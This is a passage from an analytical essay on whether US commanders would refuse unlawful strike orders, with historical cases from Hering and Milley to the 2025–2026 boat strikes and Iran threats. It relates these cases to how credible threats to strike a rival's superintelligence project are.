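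Maurer's argument is more convincing, as a strike on an AI project shows. The Air Force could almost certainly destroy a particular data centre, but that might not stop China from building superintelligence, because the company may keep copies of the model elsewhere and could rent other chips. A chairman who said only that the Air Force could destroy the building would have kept strictly to "can we" and badly misled the president. Generals are also supposed to know about the risk that China would retaliate, and which American bases it would attack. With this advice, the president would still have to decide whether a Chinese superintelligence was a worse danger than a war with China, but would know that the war might not prevent the superintelligence.

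## What happens when commanders say in advance that they would refuse?

Such statements have ended some careers but not others. In the 1970s the Air Force discharged a major merely for asking how he could trust a launch order, while Trump later promoted a general who had said publicly that he would object to an illegal one. No president is known to have gone on to give these officers such an order, so nobody knows whether they would have refused. The statements can still matter because presidents and rival governments hear them. They matter more for MAIM than for most military threats, because MAIM works only if rivals believe that officers would carry out a strike order.

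### Major Hering's question

In late 1973 Major Harold Hering was training at Vandenberg Air Force Base in California to launch Minuteman nuclear missiles. He had flown rescue missions in Vietnam and had about twenty years' service. He asked how he could know that a launch order had come from a sane president. Crews could use codes to check that an order was authentic, but not to find out why the president had given it or in what state of mind.

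The Air Force removed Hering from the class. He asked for other duties, but the Air Force moved to discharge him for failing to show acceptable qualities of leadership. At a board of inquiry, it argued that a launch officer had no need to know whether the order was lawful. Hering replied, "I do have a need to know, because I am a human being." He lost, left the Air Force and became a truck driver.

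Hering hadn't said he would refuse an order, but the Air Force had reason to worry about his question. A missile crew would have minutes to act and would know almost nothing about the crisis. If crews waited for an explanation, Soviet missiles might destroy theirs in the silos, and Soviet leaders might begin to doubt that America would retaliate. So it made sense to put the checks higher in the chain of command. Lawyers review nuclear options in advance, but they can't assess a future president's sanity, so the Air Force never really answered him.

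### Schlesinger's instruction

A few months later, Defense Secretary James Schlesinger reportedly did add a check. In the summer of 1974, as the Watergate scandal worsened for President Nixon, some officials worried about his drinking and state of mind. Schlesinger is said to have told the chairman of the Joint Chiefs, General George Brown, that commanders should check any unusual White House order with Schlesinger before acting on it. In some versions they could also check with Secretary of State Henry Kissinger. Newspapers reported the story within weeks of Nixon's resignation on 9 August, and Schlesinger later confirmed the gist of it. The instruction seems to have been oral, and it isn't clear how many commanders heard it.

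Schlesinger was on fairly firm legal ground with troop movements, since those orders normally go through the defense secretary anyway. But a nuclear order doesn't need the secretary's agreement, so he was adding a step that the president hadn't approved. He also kept the instruction secret from both Nixon and Moscow, so it couldn't discourage Nixon from giving a reckless order or reassure the Soviets. It could only have worked by obstructing such an order, and Nixon left office without giving one.

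### Kehler and Hyten on illegal nuclear orders

In November 2017, after Trump had threatened to "totally destroy" North Korea, the Republican-chaired Senate Foreign Relations Committee held a hearing on the president's power to order a nuclear attack. It was the first in Congress on that subject in over forty years, according to Asharq Al-Awsat's *Top US Nuclear Commander Would Resist Trump Strike Order*. Senators of both parties had been asking about that power.

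Robert Kehler, a retired general who had run Strategic Command, testified that the armed forces must follow legal orders but not illegal ones. He said that if he had doubted an order's legality, he would have told the president he wasn't ready to proceed. A senator asked what would happen then, and Kehler admitted he didn't know exactly. Brian McKeon, a former Pentagon official who testified with him, pointed out that a president could replace a reluctant commander or the defense secretary. Kehler also cautioned that conflicting signals about who controls nuclear weapons could weaken deterrence and the confidence of allies and the crews.

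General John Hyten, who then held Kehler's old post, went further four days later at a security conference in Halifax, Canada. If an order were illegal, he said, he would tell the president so, the president would ask what would be legal, and the two would work out other options. "It's not that complicated," he added. He also said that an officer who carries out an unlawful order can go to jail for life.

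Hyten's remarks were milder than the headlines about them. He described a president who takes the advice, and said little about what would happen if the president insisted. He also expected the conversation to end with a lawful military option, which might still be an attack. A foreign government that read only that a top general would "resist" Trump could easily have missed this.

The remarks did no visible harm to Hyten's career. Trump nominated him as vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs in 2019, and the Senate confirmed him. Congress did not pass bills to limit the president's power to use nuclear weapons first.

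### Milley's calls and his meeting

Bob Woodward and Robert Costa reported in *Peril* (2021) that General Mark Milley, chairman of the Joint Chiefs from 2019 to 2023, privately assured a Chinese general that no attack was coming and told his staff to involve him in any nuclear launch. Milley didn't announce that he would refuse an order from Trump.

On 30 October 2020, four days before the presidential election, Milley called General Li Zuocheng, his Chinese counterpart, because American intelligence suggested that Beijing feared an attack. According to Woodward and Costa, he told Li that the United States wouldn't attack, and that he would call Li beforehand if it were going to. He called again on 8 January 2021, two days after Trump's supporters stormed the Capitol, to say that the American government was steady.

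That same day Nancy Pelosi, the Speaker of the House, asked Milley what would stop an unstable president from launching nuclear weapons. Milley then gathered officers from the Pentagon's command centre. According to the book, he told them to take no launch order from anyone unless he was part of the procedure, and had each officer confirm it. Woodward and Costa write that he had Schlesinger's example in mind.

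Milley defended himself before Congress that September. He testified that Defense Secretary Mark Esper had directed the first call, that the staff of Esper's successor, Christopher Miller, had helped coordinate the second, and that other officials had received reports of both. He said he was certain that Trump didn't intend to attack China, so he was conveying the president's actual policy. He explained that he had made the remark about calling ahead to persuade Li that a war between great powers wouldn't start without warning. He said that at the meeting with his staff he had only gone over the existing procedure, in which the chairman is in the chain of communication but not the chain of command.

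Miller said he had never authorised the January call and described it as insubordination. Senator Marco Rubio urged President Biden to dismiss Milley. Critics thought that a general who promises to warn an adversary of an attack puts himself above the president. They also thought that a chairman who must be on the line before anyone acts has given himself a veto that Congress deliberately withheld.

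Milley's defence of the calls is fairly good. Generals talk to their counterparts to prevent misunderstandings, and he told Li the truth. His promise to give warning would be indefensible if he meant it literally, because it would have put American crews in danger, but he probably meant it as a figure of speech. The meeting is harder to excuse. It was proper for him to remind officers to bring him into the conversation. If he told them to do nothing without him, as the book reports, he claimed a power he didn't have, even if his reasons were good.

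Biden kept Milley on until the general retired in 2023. That September, Trump wrote that conduct like Milley's would once have been punished by death. On his last day in office, Biden pre-emptively pardoned Milley. Within days, Hegseth withdrew Milley's security detail and ordered a review that could lead to his demotion by one star.

### The lawmakers' video

The six members of Congress who released the video of 18 November 2025 were Democrats who had served in the armed forces or the intelligence agencies: Senators Mark Kelly and Elissa Slotkin, and Representatives Jason Crow, Chris Deluzio, Maggie Goodlander and Chrissy Houlahan. They took turns addressing service members and intelligence officers for about 90 seconds. None named an order they thought illegal.

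Two days later Trump wrote that all six should be arrested and tried, and called the video "SEDITIOUS BEHAVIOR, punishable by DEATH!" He also reposted a call for them to be hanged, according to Raw Story's *Fuming Trump resurrects demand for 'Seditious Six' Dem lawmakers to be charged* (2026). He soon denied threatening them with death. Seditious conspiracy requires an agreement to use force and carries at most twenty years in prison.

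The FBI began contacting the lawmakers for interviews. In February 2026 a grand jury in Washington declined to approve charges. The Dispute Index's *Trump's 'Seditious Six' prosecution post and the lawmakers' replies* (2026) covers the dispute from then to mid-November. On 12 November Trump asked online whether the six would "ever be prosecuted". Crow answered that they would "never back down from our oath to the Constitution", as quoted in Sentinel Colorado's *Trump resurrects prosecution threat of Rep. Jason Crow, Dem veterans* (2026). Spokespeople for the Justice Department and the US attorney's office wouldn't say whether prosecutors would seek charges again. Also on 12 November, a US attorney in Texas wrote to Slotkin about a separate matter, her remarks on holding people close to the president accountable.

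Kelly has had the most trouble, because he is a retired Navy captain and retired officers remain subject to military law. Hegseth censured him on 5 January 2026 and began a review that could reduce his retired rank and pay. The censure cited the military code's articles on conduct unbecoming an officer and on good order and discipline, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Can DOD Limit Retirees’ Speech?*. Hegseth complained that Kelly had created confusion about the chain of command, according to The Washington Times's (2026) summary.

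Kelly sued, and on 12 February Judge Richard Leon temporarily blocked the punishment. Courts allow the armed forces to restrict what serving members say. In 1974, for example, the Supreme Court upheld the conviction of Howard Levy, an Army doctor who had urged enlisted soldiers to refuse to go to Vietnam. But Leon found that no court had extended this rule to retired officers. He wrote that the Pentagon had "threatened the constitutional liberties of millions of military retirees" (quoted in PBS, *Judge temporarily blocks Pentagon from punishing Sen. Kelly*, 2026).

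The government appealed, and three judges heard the case on 7 May. John Bailey, for the Justice Department, argued that a "pattern of statements and conduct" showed that Kelly meant to "counsel disobedience", according to News From The States. The pattern included his later criticism of the administration's military decisions. In an exchange reported in Bloomberg Government's *Court Leans to Mark Kelly Over Pentagon in Free-Speech Fight*, Bailey said that a retired officer who does not want the obligations of membership in the armed forces must give up the benefits.

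Judge Karen Henderson was the most sympathetic to Hegseth. Reason (2026) reports that she called Kelly "a senator with a bully pulpit" and argued that if the Pentagon can court-martial retired officers, it can surely impose lesser penalties. Judge Cornelia Pillard doubted that Kelly had told anyone to disobey a lawful order. Just Security's *Lessons from the Pentagon's Empty Case Against Mark Kelly* quotes her as saying, "He never did say those words." Law360's *Mark Kelly v. Pete Hegseth, et al* (2026) predicted a split decision, and its coverage of the case ends with that hearing. Leon's injunction protects Kelly's rank and pay unless the appeals court lifts it.

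Kelly has much the better case on the words of the video alone, because the Pentagon's own manual requires troops to refuse clearly illegal orders. A fairer criticism, which Lucas (2026) makes in passing in *Judge Weighs in on War Department Censure of Sen. Mark Kelly*, is that the six did not clearly define "illegal". A sergeant who already thought the boat strikes were murder might have taken the video as a call to refuse, although a court would still have inferred that the order was lawful.

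The outcome matters for advance statements in general. Kehler had already retired when he told the Senate in 2017 that he would have questioned an illegal launch order. If Hegseth can punish a retired officer for encouraging disobedience, and can infer that encouragement from the officer's other opinions, a retired commander invited to give similar testimony may decline. States United's *Kelly v. Hegseth* (2026) describes a similar argument made to the appeal court by 73 supporters of Kelly, many of them former military leaders.

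### Guillot and Donovan before Congress

In March 2026, soon after Hegseth promised "no quarter, no mercy for our enemies" in Iran, a House member questioned a serving commander about unlawful orders. Giving no quarter means leaving no survivors, even among people who surrender, and it is one of the oldest war crimes. Defense One's *Lawmakers press SOUTHCOM on Hegseth’s ‘no quarter’ rhetoric* (2026) reports that Representative Eugene Vindman asked General Francis Donovan, the head of Southern Command, at a House hearing whether he had received an order to give no quarter. Donovan said he had been given no direct order of that kind. When asked whether such an order would be unlawful, he said only that he wouldn't follow an unlawful order. Vindman then answered the question himself, saying, "Okay, that's an unlawful order."

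Houlahan, one of the six from the video, then asked Donovan and General Gregory Guillot, the head of Northern Command, whether they would post troops outside polling places. Guillot said that this was illegal and that he wouldn't do it, and Donovan made the same commitment. Joseph Humire, a civilian Pentagon official at the hearing, preferred to "reserve the decision space" for the president. Guillot had also given his answer to Senator Jack Reed, and Just Security notes that he was right, because federal law bars troops from polling sites unless they are needed to repel armed enemies of the United States.

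The promise about polling places is much more useful than the general one because it names an act, so a president would know exactly what to expect. "I won't follow an unlawful order" commits a general to very little until someone decides which orders are unlawful, and the Justice Department claims the final authority to decide that. No statute mentions data centres. A commander asked about a strike on a Chinese AI company would probably give Donovan's first answer, and neither the senators nor Beijing would learn much from it.

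### Do such statements restrain presidents and reassure rivals?

A president who expects a public refusal has a reason not to give the order, because the refusal would be embarrassing and might lead to hearings or impeachment. Deterring such orders is probably the main benefit of a statement like Guillot's, but it is almost impossible to observe, since an order that a president decides not to give leaves no record. A president can also respond by choosing a more compliant commander, asking the Justice Department for an opinion before giving the order, or keeping the plan from anyone likely to object.

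The evidence that rivals feel reassured is also thin. Milley's first call didn't reassure Beijing for long, since he had to make another ten weeks later, though the riot at the Capitol was a new reason for alarm. Li also had good reason to be sceptical, because an American general would say "we are not going to attack you" whether or not an attack was coming. North Korea tested its longest-range missile to date less than two weeks after Hyten spoke in Halifax, which suggests that his remarks changed little there, but the test may have been planned long before.

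A public promise is more believable than a private call because breaking it can hurt the speaker. Hyten would have looked foolish, or worse, if he had later carried out an obviously illegal launch. Foreign governments that see Hegseth go after Kelly and Milley for what they said may conclude that American officers will hesitate to refuse any order. Those governments would then take American threats more seriously and trust American reassurances less.

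### What expected refusal does to MAIM

Most nuclear deterrence rests on a threat to retaliate. Once missiles have landed on American soil, an order to strike back at military targets is self-defence, and an officer who has promised to refuse only illegal orders would have no reason to refuse it. Hyten's promise therefore did little to weaken that threat. MAIM depends on a threat to strike first, possibly in peacetime and against a commercial building. An officer who had read the intelligence might have to refuse an order to carry out such a strike, so a promise to refuse unlawful orders weakens MAIM far more than it weakens ordinary deterrence.

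How much this matters depends on how badly the rival wants to continue. *Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025) models the usual argument for racing as a game between two states. If neither races, each gets 3 points. If only one races, it gets 4 and the other gets 0. If both race, each gets 2. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum warn against reading much into the numbers beyond their order, but the numbers are good enough for an illustration.

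Suppose a state that races alone gets nothing if it is successfully struck, and let *p* be the probability of a successful strike. Racing alone is then worth 4 × (1 − *p*), compared with 3 for holding back, so the threat deters only if *p* is above 25 per cent.

| Chance that the president orders a strike | Chance that officers carry it out and it works | *p* | Value of racing alone | Rival's best choice |
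|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | 90% | 36% | 2.56 | Hold back |
| 40% | 50% | 20% | 3.20 | Race |
| 80% | 50% | 40% | 2.40 | Hold back |

In the second row, doubt about the officers is enough to make the threat fail. In the third, a more determined president makes up for that doubt. But if the prize for racing alone were 12 points instead of 4, *p* would have to exceed 75 per cent, and a president with a 40 per cent chance of giving the order couldn't deter anyone even with perfectly obedient officers. The threat also fails if the rival believes that the other side is already racing, because holding back is then worth 0 and racing is worth more than that at any *p* below 100 per cent. For much the same reason, Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr doubted that MAIM would deter a rival. Expected refusal therefore makes a difference only when the threat is neither too weak to work with obedient officers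 nor strong enough to work despite doubts about them.

Several things make the effect smaller than it looks. One refusal may only delay a strike, although that could be decisive if the rival needed just a few more days. Most of the lower rungs on MAIM's escalation ladder don't depend on officers, so a rival that feared sabotage would still fear it. Beijing also can't assume that all officers would regard a strike as illegal, especially if they were told the target was a Chinese military facility.

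The worst outcome would be for a rival to count on a refusal that never comes. Suppose China's leaders read that an American admiral would never carry out an illegal strike, and they order their engineers to finish the AI model. The Office of Legal Counsel then approves the strike, and the admiral accepts its opinion and carries out the order. China would have taken a risk it might have avoided if the admiral had said nothing. The headlines about Hyten show how such a mistake could begin.

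But there is also a strong argument that MAIM's threat is itself dangerous. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum list preventive war among five ways in which an AI race could kill 100 million people or do comparable harm, though they also think carefully designed deterrence might be better than racing. A government that believes American officers would refuse to carry out a surprise attack has more reason to keep training its model, but less reason to keep its forces on alert or to strike first in a crisis. Whether to welcome advance promises to refuse therefore depends on whether one thinks MAIM would keep the peace or start a war.

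A commander could reduce the damage to deterrence by saying which strikes would be lawful as well as which wouldn't. "I would not bomb a civilian data centre, but I would bomb one that was guiding missiles at our ships" keeps the wartime threat intact and rules out only the strike that the law already forbids. However it was worded, such a statement would still weaken MAIM, because MAIM's supporters want the rival to fear an attack before any missiles are fired.

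### Obedience as a party question

In 2017 members of both parties worried about Trump's launch authority, and a Republican chaired the hearing at which Kehler spoke. By 2026 the people raising the subject were mostly Democrats. Six Democrats made the video, and Vindman, Houlahan and Reed, who pressed the generals in March, are Democrats too. Trump and Hegseth treat the reminder itself as sedition. The legal rule is the same for every president, but an officer who repeats it now may sound like a supporter of the opposition.

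This could hurt officers in two ways. A president may promote those who never mention the duty to refuse unlawful orders, which would remove the people most likely to object in private. And if an officer did refuse, half the country might see it as partisan, including some of the colleagues whose support the officer would need. Hegseth's charge that the video undermines discipline is partly self-fulfilling, because much of the division came from the response to the video. But the lawmakers could have foreseen that a video by six Democrats would look partisan, and including one Republican veteran would have helped a good deal.

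The threat that MAIM relies on would then vary with elections. If Beijing came to believe that officers would obey a president of one party but hesitate under a president of the other, it might prepare for an attack under the first and speed up its AI work under the second.

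## What happened when officers objected to real operations?

The clearest case of an officer's refusal stopping an operation is the 1999 stand-off at Pristina airport, where the refusal worked because a second government could overrule the order. In the American cases of 2025 and 2026, each operation either went ahead or was dropped, and nobody has shown that officers caused any of them to be dropped. None of these cases involved an attack on an AI project.

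| Operation | Known objection | Outcome | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blocking the runway at Pristina, 1999 | A British general refused his American superior | London backed its general | Strong, since several participants have described it |
| Boat strikes, 2025–2026 | An admiral reportedly raised legal concerns and left early | The strikes continued | Good on his departure, poor on the reasons |
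| Seizing Greenland, 2026 | The Joint Chiefs reportedly resisted planning | President Trump ruled out force | Poor, since the sources are anonymous |
| Destroying Iran's power plants and bridges, 2026 | Retired officers and lawyers objected in public | A ceasefire followed the April threat, and Trump threatened the same again in July | Good on the threats, almost none on private advice |

### Pristina airport, 1999

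NATO's air war against Yugoslavia ended in June 1999 with an agreement to let NATO peacekeepers into Kosovo. Russia wanted its own sector, but NATO refused. On 11 June a few hundred Russian troops left their peacekeeping posts in Bosnia and raced to the airport outside Pristina, Kosovo's capital. General Wesley Clark, NATO's American supreme commander in Europe, wanted British and French paratroopers to fly in and seize the airport before the Russians arrived. France withdrew its battalion, the plan lapsed, and the Russians got there first.

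Clark now feared that Moscow would fly in reinforcements, so he told the British commander of the peacekeeping force, Lieutenant General Mike Jackson, to block the runway. Jackson replied, "Sir, I'm not going to start World War Three for you," according to his memoir, which Katie Jarvis quotes in an interview with him. When Clark insisted, Jackson suggested using British armoured vehicles, because he expected London to veto their use. London let British troops isolate the airfield but not block the runway. Meanwhile, Bulgaria, Hungary and Romania kept Russian aircraft out of their airspace at Washington's request, and the reinforcements never came.

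NATO's rules gave Jackson much more room to object than an officer in a national chain of command would have. Robert Fox's *Gen. Strangelove and the Wimps* (1999) explains that governments lent NATO commanders their troops only for missions those governments had approved, and any government could use a "red card" to keep its own troops out. Fox thinks Jackson "did not exactly refuse", because he was partly telling Clark that the French, the Americans and finally the British were all using their red cards.

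Clark didn't have full support at home either. By Fox's account, he asked James Ellis, the American admiral between him and Jackson in the chain of command, for helicopters, and Ellis referred the request to Washington. General Hugh Shelton, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, consulted his British counterpart, and the two decided not to endorse Clark's plan. Shelton nevertheless told a Senate committee that September that he found Jackson's conduct "troubling". The committee's chairman, John Warner, complained that armed forces couldn't work with "second-guessing at every level of command".

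Accounts differ on the details. Fox places Jackson's remark in a teleconference on 11 June, while Jackson remembered saying it to Clark in person two days later. The Irish Times' *‘Clash of the generals’ hints at US, British tensions* reported that the British government at first admitted only to "discussions" between the generals. But nobody seriously disputes that Clark wanted the runway blocked, that Jackson resisted and that London supported Jackson.

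Whether Jackson prevented a war is much less certain. Adrian Freer, the British brigadier who negotiated with the Russians at the airfield, says in Prishtina Insight's *British Brigadier Recalls ‘World War Three’ Moment in Kosovo* that avoiding a confrontation was "absolutely right". The Russian force was small but well armed, and he thinks shooting "could have escalated very easily". His assessment seems right, though Russia had good reason not to fight a war over an airport its troops couldn't easily hold.

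Jackson objected to the order because it was dangerous, not because it was criminal. An American commander who refused to bomb a Chinese data centre for the same reason couldn't ask another government to veto the order. Jackson also didn't believe in a general right to refuse. He told Jarvis that the armed forces are properly subject to the elected government, and he had been ready to resign over Pristina. He later became head of the British Army.

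### The second strike on 2 September 2025

The boat strikes began with an attack on a vessel carrying 11 people off Venezuela. Two survived the first strike, and a second strike killed them. Admiral Frank Bradley was in charge as head of Joint Special Operations Command, which runs the most secretive American units.

In late November, The Washington Post reported that Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth had given a spoken order to kill everybody aboard. Hegseth denied it. The White House confirmed the second strike, called it lawful and said Bradley had ordered it, according to Bloomberg Government's *White House Backs Hegseth and Confirms Second Boat Strike* (2025).

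Bradley told Congress in a closed briefing on 4 December that he had received no order to kill everyone, according to lawmakers of both parties (Bloomberg Government, *Admiral Denies ‘Kill All’ Order in Boat Strike, Lawmakers Say* (2025)). Senator Tom Cotton, the Republican chairman of the Senate Intelligence Committee, told reporters that Bradley's orders were "written down in great detail" (Global News (2025)). Before the briefing, an official said Bradley would call the survivors a legitimate target because the boat was thought to still hold drugs, according to a news report reproduced by the monitoring group Airwars. Another source said the two survivors seemed to be trying to salvage the cargo.

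The Independent reports that Bradley also told lawmakers the boat was on its way to meet a larger vessel bound for Suriname, in South America. He argued that the drugs might still have reached the United States.

Those who watched the video disagreed about what it showed. Cotton defended the attack. Jim Himes, the senior Democrat on the House Intelligence Committee, accepted that there had been no "kill all" order but described "two individuals in clear distress, without any means of locomotion" (Newswav).

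This closely resembles the Pentagon's own example of an order that troops must refuse, an order to fire on the shipwrecked. If Bradley's account is accurate, though, he received no such order and made the decision himself after consulting a lawyer. Any duty to refuse would have fallen on his subordinates, who could reasonably have assumed that an admiral and his lawyer had considered whether the order was lawful. None of them is publicly known to have refused.

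American forces treated some later survivors differently. After a strike in October 2025, the Navy picked up two men and the government sent them home to Colombia and Ecuador. There is no public evidence that an objection to what happened in September caused the change, though someone may have objected.

### Why did Admiral Holsey leave?

Admiral Alvin Holsey took over Southern Command, which runs US operations in most of Latin America, in November 2024. Commanders usually keep the post for about three years. On 16 October 2025, six weeks after the first boat strike, Hegseth announced on social media that Holsey would retire at the end of the year. Military Times (2025) reported that Hegseth gave no reason, but The New York Times wrote on the day of the announcement that Holsey had voiced concerns about the strikes.

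The most detailed account comes from current and former officials who spoke to The Wall Street Journal, as summarised in The Independent's *Hegseth forced out US Navy admiral who had legal concerns*. They said Holsey worried about the strikes' "murky" legality and objected that parts of the mission were outside his control because other units in the operation answered to separate chains of command. Hegseth reportedly told him, "You're either on the team or you're not."

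The two men met at the Pentagon on 6 October with General Dan Caine, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs. Holsey offered to leave his post at that meeting, but they put the idea aside, according to a CNN source cited in Britzky's *Commander in charge of US military operations in the Caribbean retires*. CNN's sources attributed the legal worries to officials at Southern Command, not specifically to Holsey.

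Other reports suggest that the quarrel was only partly about the law. The Journal's sources said Hegseth had lost confidence in Holsey before the strikes began. *Admiral pushed out by Hegseth meets privately with senators*, by Lamothe, Robertson and Copp, reports that Hegseth was also unhappy with Southern Command's caution and its slow response to his requests, including one for a plan on Panama. People who knew the command told the reporters that it had long had fewer resources than its counterparts in the Middle East and the Pacific, which might explain some of the delay.

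The Pentagon's statements changed. Pentagon spokesman Sean Parnell called an early report of friction over the mission "a total lie". Later, a Pentagon official said Holsey "was not fired, he was asked to retire on good terms", as quoted in the Washington Examiner's *Pentagon asked admiral in charge of boat strikes operation to retire*.

Holsey hasn't publicly explained why he left. Mike Rogers, the Republican chairman of the House Armed Services Committee, spoke to him that December. Rogers said Holsey had called his reasons private and told him that his departure "had nothing to do with the operations in his command" (The New York Sun's *Commander of American Forces in Latin America Steps Down* (2025)). Jack Reed, the senior Democrat on the Senate Armed Services Committee, found Holsey "forthcoming" about the command relationships but thought there was more to learn.

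Hegseth almost certainly wanted Holsey out. Several news organisations reported this, citing different officials, and the Pentagon eventually admitted asking him to go. Holsey plausibly raised legal doubts, but that claim rests on anonymous sources, and nobody reports that he refused an order. Rogers, the only lawmaker to relay Holsey's reasons on the record, contradicts the idea that the strikes drove him out. However, Rogers's account is second-hand, and an admiral days from retirement might have had reasons to say little.

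Holsey's departure didn't slow the campaign for long, if at all. When he handed over to his deputy on 12 December 2025, American forces had carried out at least 22 strikes and killed at least 87 people. The 73rd disclosed strike, on 30 November 2026, was the first in more than a month and brought the Associated Press's count to at least 246 dead (Inquisitr's *US military kills 6 in Caribbean strike on alleged drug-trafficking boat* (2026)). A strike on 5 December killed two more people, according to CBS News' *U.S. military destroys alleged drug boat in Caribbean Sea, killing 2 people* (2026). Roughly two-thirds of the strikes and of the deaths came after Holsey left.

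Other checks haven't stopped the strikes either. A Senate measure to bar them failed, although two Republicans supported it, according to Just Security. In May 2026, the Pentagon's inspector general began reviewing how commanders choose the targets, but the review won't cover whether the strikes are legal, PBS reports.

Officials told The Intercept (2026) that the Pentagon's review of its 2025 attacks counted no civilians among the dead. But an officer on the Joint Staff had said in a classified briefing that some of those killed on 2 September may have been victims of human trafficking. If that account is accurate, even people who knew of this possibility didn't stop the campaign, and the crews were less likely to know of it.

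### Did generals resist a plan to seize Greenland?

Trump has long wanted the United States to own Greenland, a self-governing territory of Denmark, which is a NATO ally. In early January 2026, days after American forces captured Venezuela's president, the White House said that using the armed forces to acquire Greenland was "always an option". Reports that the military resisted are much less well established than the threat itself.

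Those reports go back mainly to a British newspaper, the Mail on Sunday. On 10 January it cited unnamed sources who said Trump had asked Joint Special Operations Command to prepare an invasion plan. The sources said the Joint Chiefs were resisting because an invasion would be illegal and Congress wouldn't support it. The generals had supposedly tried to distract Trump with other ideas, such as intercepting Russian ships or attacking Iran. No officer has confirmed any of this on the record.

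On 21 January, Trump told the World Economic Forum in Davos that he wouldn't use force to take Greenland. The same day, he announced a framework for a deal on the island and dropped his threatened tariffs on eight European countries. European governments had protested and sent small contingents of troops to Greenland, stock markets had fallen sharply the day before, and some Republicans in Congress opposed an invasion. Any of these could explain why he changed course, even without objections from the generals.

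Even if the newspaper's story is accurate, it doesn't show that the generals refused an order. The Joint Chiefs could argue against an invasion but had no authority to block one. Military staffs routinely plan for operations that nobody intends to carry out, so a request for a plan isn't an order to invade. If the generals did steer Trump toward Iran, they chose a dangerous way to avoid a bad order. The United States attacked Iran seven weeks later, though there is no evidence that the generals' efforts led to the attack.

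One officer's disagreement over Greenland did become public, though it concerned a speech rather than a plan. In April 2025 the Space Force dismissed Colonel Susannah Meyers, who commanded the American base there. She had written to the people on the base that Vice President JD Vance's criticism of Denmark didn't reflect the base's views. The Pentagon said it wouldn't tolerate actions that undermined the chain of command or Trump's agenda. Generals who knew of her case had good reason to keep any doubts about an invasion private.

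### The threats against Iran's power plants and bridges

At the start of April 2026, a month into the Iran war, Trump said in a national address that the United States would bomb Iran "back to the Stone Ages" if it didn't give in. He also threatened its bridges and power plants. On 7 April he wrote that "a whole civilization will die tonight".

An army may lawfully attack a particular power plant or bridge that supports enemy forces, but a plan to destroy all of a country's power plants and bridges to break its will would be very hard to justify legally. More than a hundred lawyers, academics and former officials signed a letter of "profound concern" about American officials' statements, according to Axios' *Trump's Iran threats raise moral stakes for military members*. Rachel VanLandingham, the retired Air Force lawyer, told Axios that Trump's threat was itself a war crime because it was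 meant to terrify civilians. Trump told reporters that the real war crime was "allowing Iran to have a nuclear weapon". A White House spokeswoman said Iran could avoid greater destruction by making a deal.

Retired General Joseph Votel, who ran Central Command from 2016 to 2019, called the "Stone Ages" remark "shocking". He said he would examine closely whether each target really served Iran's armed forces, and would talk to the secretary if it mainly served civilians. When the interviewer asked what he would do if the secretary told him to go ahead anyway, Votel said "my option is to step aside." These answers were more cautious than the title of SpyTalk's article, *Former CENTCOM Commander Advises Military Commanders to Refuse “Illegal” Orders*, suggests.

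Votel described much the same course that the chairman's lawyer had reportedly recommended, and it would also leave a successor to carry out the order. Votel's earlier steps might do more good, because a commander who reviews the list target by target could get some targets removed. Votel did not oppose the war, and thought the United States still needed a credible military threat while it negotiated.

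Trump announced a ceasefire that week, and the attack he had threatened didn't happen. By then American strikes had mainly hit military and nuclear sites, Axios reported, although they had also killed civilians, including the children at the Minab school. Caine said the armed forces had followed their normal procedures. Nothing made public so far shows why the threatened attack didn't happen. The threat may have been a bargaining tactic from the start, in which case no officer had an order to refuse. Or Central Command may have warned Trump in private that it couldn't lawfully do what he was describing.

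Fighting resumed in July, and American forces struck Iran's unfinished nuclear power plant at Darkhovin. On 22 July, Trump again threatened to bomb bridges and power plants. The next day, Senate Judiciary Committee members Peter Welch and Richard Blumenthal (2026) wrote to Admiral Brad Cooper, the head of Central Command. They asked him to promise a documented legal analysis of each target that might be civilian infrastructure, and to make the records available to Congress. They also asked whether the officers who approve target packages are legally responsible for them.

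The two senators could quote another serving commander in support. General Alexus Grynkewich, who runs US forces in Europe, had testified in March about Russia's attacks on Ukraine's infrastructure. He told senators that attacking a civilian population usually "just hardens their resolve". A general could make this kind of argument to a president without questioning the president's authority, because it concerns whether the bombing would work.

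No serving officer is publicly known to have refused an order connected with either threat, but in August several commanders formally disagreed with Hegseth about the war. The Washington Post's *Military leaders warn Hegseth against extending Iran war operations* (2026) reports on the Secretary of Defense Orders Book, a classified document that sets out where forces will go. The 14 August edition kept some troops in the Middle East through September and others into 2027. The heads of the European, Pacific and Southern commands and the Navy's top admiral, Daryl Caudle, recorded a "non-concur", meaning that they disagreed with the order but would carry it out.

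They complained about resources. Caudle warned that barely a quarter of the Navy's destroyers were ready to deploy. Admiral Samuel Paparo of the Pacific command objected to lending an aircraft carrier group and destroyers. Commanders often use the orders book to point out risks, but one person familiar with it said some had been franker than usual. The Post's sources were anonymous, and Parnell wouldn't discuss the document.

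An order to bomb a Chinese data centre would most likely go to whoever holds Paparo's post. Paparo put his disagreement with Hegseth in writing but still carried out the order to lend ships, much as Huntington and Feaver would want. Because that order was plainly lawful, his response gives little evidence of what he would do with an unlawful one. But it is the best recent evidence of how four-star officers handle a lawful order they think is a serious mistake.

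### Objections that leave no trace

The public record probably makes officers' objections look less effective than they are. Suppose presidents considered ten reckless attacks, and advisers talked them out of five. The other five would go ahead, and reporters would later find the officers who had argued against them. The public would know only of the five objections that failed, because the successful ones were made in closed meetings and left no attack for reporters to investigate.

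In 1998, the service chiefs objected to bombing a tannery in Sudan, and President Clinton dropped the target. Their objection appears to have worked, but few people would know about it if reporters hadn't investigated the destruction of the Al-Shifa factory.

Orders that a president holds back for fear of an objection are just as hard to detect. When a military lawyer removes a power station from a draft target list, the record goes into a classified file that may stay closed for decades.

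Other distortions make resistance look more effective than it was. Officials who tell reporters about a president's wild ideas have a reason to take credit for stopping them. When a president backs down, as Trump did over Greenland, the cause may be pressure from allies, investors or Congress rather than the generals' objections. To show that an objection worked, a historian would need at least a record of it from before the decision and some sign that the president took it seriously.

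## Would enough officers refuse to stop an order?

A few refusals would seldom stop an American strike, because a president can usually find someone else to carry it out. Most troops recognise a duty to disobey some orders, but far fewer say they would disobey particular ones. How much refusals achieve depends on how many people a strike needs, how quickly others can replace those who refuse, and whether everyone involved judges the order the same way.

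### What troops say they would do

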